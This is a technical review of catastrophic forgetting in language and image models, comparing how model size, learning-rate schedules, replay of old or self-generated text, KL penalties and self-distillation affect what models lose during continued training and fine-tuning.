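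A possible reason is that pre-trained models keep different classes further apart. The average overlap between the features of different classes was 0.47 in a pre-trained ResNet and 0.91 in one trained from scratch, where zero means no overlap. Larger pre-trained models had even less overlap. With less overlap, training on trucks should disturb the features for cats less, much as French argued for the small networks of the 1990s.

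Ramasesh and colleagues found no case in which longer pre-training increased forgetting, the opposite of Springer's result. Their models were trained on photographs and may not have reached the point where more pre-training starts to do harm. In a preliminary experiment with language models, larger models also forgot less, but the improvement did not follow the regular pattern seen in the image models.

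Later results for language models show a smaller benefit from size. Ibrahim's group compared models with 405 million and about 10 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens from the Pile and then 300 billion from SlimPajama, the newer English collection. Loss on the Pile rose by 0.27 nats in the small model and 0.23 in the large one, so making the model 24 times larger reduced forgetting by only 0.04 nats. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* also reports only a marginal benefit from size after further pre-training on specialized text.

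The small model in this experiment forgot some of the first collection when it learned the two in sequence, even though it had enough capacity for both. When Ibrahim's group trained a model of the same size on both collections together, it did as well on each as a model trained on that collection alone.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, found a much larger effect of size among smaller models. They call the later training "finetuning", but it was next-word prediction on raw text. Their five models had between 41 million and 1.27 billion parameters and had pre-trained on roughly 100 tokens per parameter. Each then trained on 300,000 to 30 million tokens of one kind of text, with up to 5% of the pre-training text mixed in. From 1,500 such runs, the researchers fitted a formula for each of 12 kinds of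 text:

$$L_{\text{after}} = L_{\text{before}} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1 + Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the original text, $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the number of distinct new tokens and $p$ the share of old text in the mixture. The other letters are positive constants. More new text increases forgetting, while a larger model or more old text reduces it. The table gives the rise in loss for 30 million new tokens, calculated from the published constants. The constants are rounded, so the second decimal is approximate.

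| New text | 41 million parameters | 41 million, with 1% old text | 1.27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 1.82 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Scientific papers | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Increasing model size helps most when the model is very small. For scientific papers, the formula gives a rise of 0.17 nats at 405 million parameters, close to the 0.11 nats at 1.27 billion. This makes the small difference between Ibrahim's two models less surprising.

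On average, the formula predicts the final loss to within 0.5%. Most of that loss is the known starting value, so the error is a larger percentage of the increase caused by forgetting, especially when that increase is small.

### The learning rate

The constant $E$ in Bethune's formula is 0.05 or 0.06 nats for every kind of text, so some forgetting remains even when a very large model is trained on very little new text. Bethune and colleagues attribute this forgetting to the learning rate.

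Pre-training usually starts with a short warm-up to a high learning rate, which then falls slowly, often to a tenth of its peak. The large updates at a high rate make fast progress but keep the weights fluctuating, and the small updates at the end let them settle. A model that continues training at the low final rate learns new text slowly, so developers often raise the rate again. This re-warming disrupts the settled weights whatever the new text contains.

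Ibrahim's group showed this by re-warming a model's learning rate and continuing to train it on the Pile, its original training data. Returning to the original peak learning rate raised the loss on the Pile by as much as 0.1 nats, and doubling that rate raised it by 0.2. When the model trained on SlimPajama instead, the loss on the Pile rose by as much as 0.35 and 0.45 nats at the same two rates. Roughly 30% to 45% of the early damage therefore occurred even without a new kind of text. The model recovered only slowly, even when it continued training on the Pile.

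Keeping the learning rate at the low value it had at the end of the earlier training caused the least forgetting, but raising the rate and then lowering it again helped models learn the new data better. The length of the warm-up made almost no difference after 50 billion tokens.

Marek and colleagues found that lower learning rates reduced forgetting in small models, even when the models learned the new language equally well. They trained the models to the same loss in English, then to the same loss in Spanish at different learning rates. The benefit shrank as the rate fell, and halving an already low rate doubled the number of steps needed. Mixing in old text, or text that the model had generated itself, allowed fast training with little forgetting.

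A high learning rate in pre-training, however, made the models forget less later. Marek's group cites evidence that high rates lead to flatter regions of the loss landscape, which may be why.

One way to avoid re-warming is an infinite learning-rate schedule. The rate rises once, falls to a moderate value and stays there from one dataset to the next. When developers want a finished model, they train a copy while quickly lowering the rate. Later training continues from the version saved before this reduction. Ibrahim's group tried the schedule on three batches of similar text and saw negligible forgetting, but the similarity made this an easy test.

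*Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) reports a harder test. Researchers in Montreal trained a 570-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of English web text, then on 100 billion tokens of computer code. The table shows the model's average score on seven English benchmarks afterwards.

| Learning rate during the code training | Code only (%) | Half code, half old web text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raised to 0.0003, then lowered | 38.58 | 46.37 |
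| Infinite schedule, held at 0.0002 | 39.31 | 46.81 |
| Infinite schedule, held at 0.0001 | 40.09 | 46.39 |

The better infinite schedule added 1.5 points, while mixing in old text added almost 8. Some of those 1.5 points may come from a lower learning rate, because the infinite schedules held the rate at a third or two-thirds of the ordinary schedule's peak. The lower of these rates left the model slightly worse at predicting code. A fairer comparison would include an ordinary schedule with a lower peak.

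The same researchers trained an image model to predict hidden patches, a task similar to BEiT's. They trained it on ImageNet, then on pictures of places, then on satellite images. With the ordinary schedule and no old pictures mixed in, its ImageNet accuracy, measured with a linear classifier, fell from 60.3% to 33.4%. With the infinite schedule, it ended at 36.4%. Predicting hidden patches therefore did little to protect this model from forgetting once the new pictures were different enough.

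### Old text in the mix

Replaying old text has the largest and most consistent effect on forgetting of any condition here that a developer can choose freely. Ibrahim's group kept the total amount of training fixed, so each old token took the place of a new one. The table gives the results for the 405-million-parameter model.

| Share of old text | Newer English: rise in old loss | Newer English: new loss | German: rise in old loss | German: new loss |
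|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.27 | 2.50 | 1.39 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 2.50 | 0.66 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 0.06 | 2.51 | 0.40 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 2.51 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| 25% | – | – | 0.16 | 1.16 |
| 50% | −0.01 | 2.54 | 0.07 | 1.22 |
| New model trained on both from the start | 0.00 | 2.53 | 0.09 | 1.25 |

Mixing in 1% old text removed two-thirds of the forgetting after the English training and about half after the German, with almost no reduction in learning. Bethune's group recommends 1% as a rule of thumb, but their models saw at most 30 million distinct new tokens. After 200 billion tokens of German, loss on the old text still rose by 0.66 nats with 1% mixed in. Ibrahim and colleagues chose 5% for English and 25% for German in their main comparisons.

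The last two rows also show that a model of this size could learn German well while its loss on the Pile rose by only 0.07 nats. Most of the 1.39-nat increase without replay therefore came from how the model was trained.

Benchmark scores moved in the same direction, but by less. The model's average on English tests was 34.0% before the German training, 29.2% after it, and 32.5% when a quarter of the training text came from the old data. The model is small and scored poorly to begin with, so its scores had little room to fall.

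Developers can use this method only if they have the old text or a good substitute. Many companies that release a model's weights keep its training data private.

### Distance and order of the new text

Forgetting also depends on how much the new text differs from the old. The German experiment is the clearest example, although Ibrahim's model trained on less German than newer English. In Bethune's results, mathematics problems differed more from the original web text than Wikipedia did, and caused much more forgetting. Llama 2's loss of in-context learning after training on Basque also fits this pattern.

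Cossu's language experiments showed mild forgetting, but Yıldız, Punia and colleagues (2024) argued in *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models* that such studies could not settle what happens over a long sequence of subjects. They trained GPT-2 models on 159 subjects in turn, using 6.6 billion tokens of text from Wikipedia and academic papers.

In one version, each subject came after a similar one, starting with those closest to GPT-2's original training text. In the other, the order was random. The table gives average perplexity across the subjects, measured just after the model trained on each subject and again at the end of the whole sequence.

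| Model | Before training | Similar order: just after each subject | Similar order: at the end | Random order: just after each subject | Random order: at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million parameters | 27.90 | 19.46 | 27.52 | 21.04 | 22.47 |
| 345 million | 21.54 | 16.58 | 20.11 | 16.84 | 19.01 |
| 774 million | 18.89 | 14.33 | 18.68 | 15.13 | 17.19 |
| 1.5 billion | 17.36 | 12.28 | 15.29 | 13.89 | 15.24 |

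Models learned each subject better in the similar order but forgot more of it. The smallest model gained 8.4 points during training but had lost 8.1 of them by the end. In random order, it gained 6.9 points and lost only 1.4. The similar order put all the Wikipedia subjects before the academic ones, so by the end the models had not trained on an encyclopedia article for a long time. A random order keeps returning to both kinds of text, which probably works like unplanned replay.

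Yıldız and colleagues conclude that small models both learn and forget the most. The smallest model's perplexity did change by the most points when the training domains were ordered by similarity. But the model with 774 million parameters also lost almost all of its gains in that order, so forgetting did not decrease steadily with model size. The largest model ended at nearly the same perplexity with or without that ordering.

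Ibrahim's group also got poor results when they trained a model on SlimPajama one source at a time, and they recommend mixing the sources where possible. A developer who receives medical, legal and financial documents together should shuffle them, even though training on one subject at a time would give better scores on the latest subject.

The order of training can affect learning as well as forgetting. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) pre-trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, first on either English or something else, such as code or Finnish, and then mostly on English. Models that started with something else ended up worse at English. The models that started with English saw far more of it in total, which may explain part of the gap. A model may score poorly on a subject at the end of training because it never learned the subject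 well, which is why Yıldız's measurements just after training on each subject are useful.

### How strong the evidence is

The table covers continued training on unlabelled data, except where it notes otherwise.

| Condition | Effect on forgetting | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More old text in the later training | Less | Strong: large effects in several studies, with models of up to 10 billion parameters |
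| New text further from the old | More | Strong: consistent across languages, subjects and images |
| Higher learning rate in later training | More | Strong: it holds at equal learning in small models, and re-warming does damage even without new text |
| More new text | More | Moderate: 1,500 runs, but at most 30 million distinct new tokens |
| Larger model | Less | Moderate: the direction is fairly consistent, but the benefit is small between 405 million and 10 billion parameters |
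| More pre-training tokens per parameter | More | Moderate for small language models: the evidence from OLMo-1B involves instruction tuning, and image models showed no such effect |
| Similar subjects grouped together | More | Limited: mainly one study of GPT-2, with almost no final difference in the largest model |
| Infinite learning-rate schedule | Slightly less | Limited: small gains that a lower learning rate may partly explain |
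| Higher learning rate in pre-training | Less | Limited: one experiment on models with 6 million parameters |

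## Can a self-supervised loss protect a model during supervised fine-tuning?

An added self-supervised loss can prevent most forgetting during supervised fine-tuning if it keeps the model's predictions close to what they were before. Replaying text the model wrote does this. Next-word prediction on text from other sources may not, and in one experiment it made a chat model forget more than plain fine-tuning did. In a study of small chat models, the best form of replay reduced the average drop in general test scores from 28 points to 2.4. Replay takes extra computation, and its effect on rare knowledge is largely untested.

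### The combined loss

All the replay methods minimize a sum of two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{keep}}$$

$L_{\text{new}}$ is the ordinary loss on the new task, for example on the words of each written answer. $L_{\text{keep}}$, weighted by $\lambda$, is a loss on other text, called replay data. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives plain fine-tuning, while a very large $\lambda$ keeps the model from learning the new task. Fine-tuning for the first GPT combined classification and next-word prediction losses in the same way, but computed both on the new task's text.

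Replay data can come from the original training text, from a substitute, or from the model itself. The developer also chooses what the model should predict on it. Under the next-word loss, the target is the word that actually comes next. Under a KL penalty, a frozen copy of the old model processes the same text, and the targets are its probabilities for every possible next word:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x_{<i}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big)$$

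Here $p_0$ is the old model and $p_\theta$ the model in training.

### A model that writes its own revision exercises

Sun, Ho and Lee (2019) introduced an early version for language models in *LAMOL*. They trained the smallest GPT-2 on one labelled task after another, writing every example as a context, a question and an answer. The model learned both to produce the answer from the context and question and to produce the whole example after a special marker. The second skill let it write examples of earlier tasks before it started a new one. One generated example contains the film review "it's a movie that's not worth a look", a question about its sentiment and the answer "negative".

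The table gives results for three tasks: judging film reviews, identifying who did what in a sentence, and tracking a restaurant booking. The scores are averages over all six possible task orders.

| Training | Average score after the last task |
|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 39.3 |
| With a next-word loss on the new examples only | 44.8 |
| The same, plus generated old examples (5% of the size of the new task) | 74.9 |
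| The same, plus generated old examples (20%) | 79.7 |
| The same, plus stored real examples (20%) | 81.0 |
| All tasks together | 81.5 |

The second row is the most useful for judging the added-loss claim because it includes a self-supervised loss but no old text. Nearly all of the protection came from the old examples. Without them, adding the loss closed only about an eighth of the gap between plain fine-tuning and joint training, and even this small gain is uncertain because scores depended heavily on task order.

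Generated examples were worse than real ones. In a longer sequence of five tasks, using real examples equal to 5% of each new task's data scored 74.5, slightly better than the 74.3 from using generated examples equal to 20%. Some generated examples belonged to the wrong task, such as a film review after the marker for database queries. Sun and colleagues also found that longer paragraphs were harder to generate well. In *Enhancing Lifelong Language Learning by Improving Pseudo-Sample Generation*, Kanwatchara, Horsuwan and colleagues likewise warn that poor samples can fail to preserve performance on complex tasks with long texts.

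### Why the model's own text works

Next-word training on a model's own samples is, on average, the same as a KL penalty towards the old model. Let $x$ be a whole text sampled from $p_0$. By the definition of KL divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_0}[\log p_0(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_0}[-\log p_\theta(x)].$$

The first term depends only on the old model, so training can't change it. The second is the average next-token loss on the old model's samples, because $\log p_\theta(x)$ is the sum of the log probabilities of the text's tokens. Lowering that loss therefore lowers the divergence by the same amount.

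The equality holds only if the samples are drawn from the old model's unaltered probabilities. LAMOL chose each word from the 20 most likely, so its loss pulled the new model towards a slightly less varied version of the old one.

The KL penalty and the next-word loss on words sampled from the old model have the same gradient on average, but the next-word loss is noisier. Let $q$ be the model's current probabilities for the next word and $q_0$ the old ones. The gradient of the KL penalty with respect to the scores that go into softmax is $q - q_0$. The gradient of the next-word loss on a sampled word $w$ is $q - e_w$, where $e_w$ is 1 for that word and 0 for all others. The old model samples each word with its probability in $q_0$, so $e_w$ averages out to $q_0$.

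The model in the earlier example gives "tea" and "coffee" equal probability. When fine-tuning begins, $q$ equals $q_0$, so the gradient of the KL penalty is zero. The next-word loss, however, is computed on sampled texts, each of which contains one of the two words. A text with "tea" raises the score for "tea" and lowers the score for "coffee", even though the model needs no correction. Texts with "coffee" have the opposite effect, but the changes cancel only over many samples.

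With text from another source, the next-word loss has a different goal. If $r$ is the distribution of that text and $H(r)$ its entropy, a constant, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim r}[-\log p_\theta(x)] = H(r) + D_{\text{KL}}(r \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

The loss now pulls the model towards $r$. If "tea" follows 95% of the time in the new source, the model learns to give "tea" a probability of 95%. A KL penalty on the same text still pulls the model towards an even split, because the text supplies only the contexts and the old model supplies the targets.

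### From arithmetic to Verilog

The experiments in *Forgetting in Language Models* compare the two losses. In the simplest, a model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. Each problem is a short string such as "add 3 4 7 | 5 8 9 = 0 9 3 6". With ordinary training, accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed as the model learned new ones. In the other version, a frozen copy of the model generated examples of the old tasks before each new task, and training on these examples eliminated the forgetting. The tasks suit this method unusually well because the generated problems look exactly like the original ones.

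For a more realistic test, Marek and colleagues trained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. They used a low learning rate and a large weight on the replay loss ($\lambda = 10$). Plain training taught the model the mathematical text well but made it worse at web text. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, and self-generated text worked as well as real web text. The next-word loss did only slightly worse. LoRA, which trains small added sets of weights instead of the whole network, led to less learning and more forgetting than plain training.

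Both stages of that experiment used raw text, so it doesn't test supervised fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues tested that in the Verilog experiment, where they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 descriptions of electronic circuits paired with code in Verilog, a language for designing hardware. They measured forgetting by average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of science, general knowledge and common sense.

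Meta has not published Llama's pre-training data, so the experiment used two substitutes. One was the pre-training text of OLMo 3, a different model. The other was text that Llama generated when prompted with only the marker that begins a document. Even after instruction tuning, Llama produced text like its pre-training data, including the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and the opening lines of a Python program.

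| Added loss | OLMo 3's training text | Llama's own text |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Almost no forgetting | Almost no forgetting |
| Next-word prediction | More forgetting than plain fine-tuning | Worse than the KL penalty |

The top-left and bottom-left cells use the same documents, so the text alone can't explain the difference. Marek and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction forced the model to learn a second new distribution on top of Verilog, which is consistent with the derivation. They attribute the weaker result with Llama's own text to small batches and noisier gradients. Next-word prediction therefore protects a model when the text is close to what the model already predicts. Both the original pre-training text and the model's own samples meet that condition.

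This is one chat model and one new task, and the three tests don't measure whether the model still behaves like an assistant.

### What a chat model should replay

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) tested assistant behaviour directly in *InstructReplay*. They taught three chat models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters (SmolLM3, Qwen3 and Phi-4-mini) new facts from engineering documents or recent biomedical articles. Each training set had 9,600 questions, with answers that averaged about 30 tokens.

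Plain fine-tuning shortened the models' median answer on tests of instruction following from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter to a friend in lowercase, SmolLM3 wrote 155 words before fine-tuning. Afterward, it wrote "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." Accuracy on MMLU fell by only 0.4 points on average because the researchers, like Li and Lee, scored it from the probabilities of the listed answers.

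The researchers then added different replay losses. The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over the three models and two subjects. The average loss covers five general tests and ignores gains.

| Added loss | Instruction following | Mathematics | Average loss | New facts gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −44.9 | −28.0 | 28.1 | 15.2 |
| KL penalty on the new answers | −43.3 | −12.7 | 20.6 | 14.0 |
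| KL penalty on text the model wrote without a prompt | −14.2 | −6.2 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| Next-word loss on a public dataset's answers to general instructions | −7.4 | −4.3 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Next-word loss on the model's own answers to those instructions | −4.0 | −0.3 | 3.1 | 15.0 |
| KL penalty on the model's own answers to those instructions | −2.6 | −0.2 | 2.4 | 15.5 |

The models learned about the same amount in every version, so the lower forgetting didn't come from learning less. The fourth and fifth rows use the same instructions and loss, and differ mainly in who wrote the answers. Replaying the dataset's answers caused more than twice as much forgetting. The choice between a next-word loss and a KL penalty mattered much less. The bottom two rows differ by only 0.7 points, so noisy gradients were evidently a small problem here.

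A KL penalty directly constrains the model only in the contexts where the developer applies it. Applying it to the new answers did little to preserve instruction following, although this version covered only about a tenth as many tokens as the others. Applying it to unprompted text, sampled as in the Verilog experiment, recovered about two-thirds of the lost instruction following. That text contains few exchanges with a user, so it provides little training in acting as an assistant.

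The general instructions and the tests cover similar skills, namely mathematics, code and instruction following, which probably favours the method. Shi and colleagues did not test whether it preserves safety behaviour or the ability to handle long documents. Models also still lost some performance with the method, including 4.6 points on MMLU for SmolLM3 after fine-tuning on the engineering questions.

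An experiment on a much larger model gives weaker evidence for replaying a model's own answers. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on a mixture of 17% medical questions and 83% general instructions. To approximate the model's original instruction data, they prompted it with only the marker that opens a user's turn and collected 100,000 instructions that it wrote in response.

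The original model averaged 39.00 on four difficult tests, and 38.81 after fine-tuning that included its own unfiltered answers to the generated instructions. Replacing those answers with each of eight public instruction datasets gave averages from 35.91 to 38.81, so the best public dataset did equally well. The highest score, 39.21, came from choosing the best of nine answers written by three models, including GPT-4, so the best answers don't always have to come from the model being trained. These differences are small, and the comparison has no version trained on the medical questions alone, so the total benefit of replay is unclear.

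### Protection beyond the replayed tasks

Nobody can list everything a model can do, so replay is much more useful if it also protects abilities that the replayed text doesn't exercise. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, tested for this in Qwen3 models. They taught each model to answer medical exam questions and replayed four other tasks: general exam questions, school mathematics, everyday reasoning and yes-or-no questions. In one version, the old model wrote both the questions and the answers. They then tested the models on four datasets not used for replay.

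| Average change on the four unreplayed tests (points) | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | −6.01 | −4.38 | −3.50 |
| Replay of real examples | −2.00 | −1.27 | −1.25 |
| Replay of generated examples | +0.61 | +0.31 | +0.76 |

Generated examples did better than real ones, whereas with LAMOL the real ones did better. Qwen3 can write more convincing questions than the smallest GPT-2 could, and its answers stay closer to its own predictions than a dataset's answers do. However, the unreplayed tests, which include science exam questions and arithmetic word problems, are fairly similar to the replayed tasks, so the result is weaker evidence about very different abilities, such as translation.

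The models lost some correct answers even though the averages were positive. With generated replay, the three models, from smallest to largest, gave wrong answers to 11.3%, 6.7% and 4.0% of the questions they had originally answered correctly. New correct answers to other questions made up for these losses in the average.

Variety in the replayed tasks was important. When the 4-billion-parameter model learned to classify the stance of a text, plain fine-tuning lowered its score on the unreplayed tests by 4.3 points. The score still fell by 4.0 points when one old task was replayed, but it rose by 1.1 points when generated examples of all four old tasks were replayed.

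Cho and colleagues also let the model choose which two of the four tasks to replay. When the 4-billion-parameter model was given information about the new task, its choices preserved 95.7% of the correct answers, compared with 92.9% for a random choice. The smaller models' choices were no better than random. In a single trial run, a 1.7-billion-parameter model proposed additional tasks, and its accuracy on arithmetic word problems then fell from 78.3% to 19.5%, partly because many of its answers no longer contained a readable final number. The trial had no comparison run without the proposed tasks, so they may not have caused the drop.

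### Self-distillation

Self-distillation builds protection against forgetting into the new task's training targets. A copy of the model, the teacher, is given the question and a correct answer. The student is given only the question and is trained to match the teacher's next-word probabilities. The targets are therefore the model's own predictions, shifted towards the correct answer.

In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which Shenfeld and colleagues proposed in 2026, the student writes an attempt and the teacher supplies targets for each word in it. According to *iSDFT* (2026), the same abbreviation refers to an earlier method in which the model rewrites the training answers once, before ordinary fine-tuning. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) proposed a third version, which computes the teacher's targets along the correct answer instead of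 an attempt. The paper compared this version and SDFT with ordinary fine-tuning on news the models had never seen.

| News accuracy / average on five general tests (%) | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5 / 64.4 | 1.0 / 62.0 | 0.3 / 66.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.8 / 57.4 | 35.5 / 54.7 | 48.3 / 60.5 |
| Self-distillation on the model's attempts | 10.3 / 59.7 | 7.8 / 57.6 | 5.8 / 65.1 |
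| Self-distillation on the correct answers | 38.0 / 57.9 | 38.8 / 54.4 | 45.8 / 61.9 |

SDFT caused the least forgetting but taught the models very little of the news. A model that knows nothing about an event answers wrongly, and once a sentence has gone wrong, the teacher's targets for the rest of it are of little use. SDFT had mixed results in subjects where the models started with some relevant knowledge. Zhu and colleagues found that it raised Qwen2.5's chemistry score from 30.8% to 63.3% but cut Llama's score on software tools from 52.6% to 35.1%. On the news, models trained by self-distillation on the correct answers learned about as much as with ordinary fine-tuning but forgot nearly as much. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, their general average was 1.4 points better for Llama, 0.5 points better for Qwen2.5 and slightly worse for Qwen3.

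*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) gives a theoretical result more favourable to SDFT-style training. It treats reasoning as a route through a network of possible steps. Training with a hint that names only the difficult steps changes the model only at those steps, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes it at every step of the demonstrated route and can overwrite easy steps that older tasks also need. The proof assumes that the tasks never conflict at the difficult steps and that pre-training has already taught the easy ones. The second assumption doesn't fit well when the model is learning a news fact it has never seen.

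Training on a model's own attempts doesn't guarantee protection either, because the teacher's targets can still pull the model away from its old predictions. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained several Qwen base models on mathematics. The table gives changes for Qwen3-8B-Base. In the last three rows, the student trained on its own attempts.

| Training | Mathematics | Seven other tests |
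|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | +16.0 | −2.8 |
| Teacher: the original model with a correct solution in its prompt | −3.0 | −0.1 |
| Teacher: a copy already fine-tuned on written solutions | +13.0 | −4.1 |
| Teacher: a copy already trained by reinforcement learning | +14.2 | +0.8 |

The students of the last two teachers learned similar amounts of mathematics, but one forgot more than a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning, while the other forgot nothing on average. The student whose teacher had a correct solution in its prompt kept its old abilities but learned no mathematics.

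### What the protection costs

Every replay method adds computation. A KL penalty requires an extra pass through the frozen old model for each batch of replay text, unless the developer has stored its probabilities. Marek and colleagues limited the extra work by making the replay batches a quarter of the size of the new ones. Shi and colleagues doubled the number of sequences in each step and replayed about 3 million tokens of answers. This still takes little compute for small models. Their biomedical runs took the equivalent of at most 2.2 hours on one graphics processor. SDFT has to generate new attempts throughout training.

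If the total number of examples is fixed, replay also displaces new material. Cho and colleagues replaced 59 of 256 medical questions with replay examples that used answers written by the model. The largest drop on a test left out of the replay shrank from 1.6 points to 0.7, but the gain on medical questions also fell, from 1.2 points to 0.5. Even if the number of examples isn't fixed, a model needs spare capacity to learn new material while keeping its old predictions.

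Replay samples are less likely to cover rare knowledge, because they contain facts roughly as often as the model would normally mention them. If a fact comes up once in 10 million tokens of the model's writing, a replay set of 3 million tokens would leave it out about three times in four. The model might still remember the fact, since replay can also protect knowledge related to what is in the samples, but the loss would include no term for it. Benchmarks of common skills would be unlikely to show that the fact had been forgotten.

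Replay preserves errors along with knowledge, because it trains the model to match the old model's predictions whether or not they are true. Cho and colleagues didn't check their generated answers against an outside source, and they acknowledge that replay can reproduce a model's mistakes. This could become a problem when fine-tuning is meant to correct the model. If a developer teaches it the name of a new prime minister while replaying text that names the previous one, the two losses train the model to give conflicting answers.
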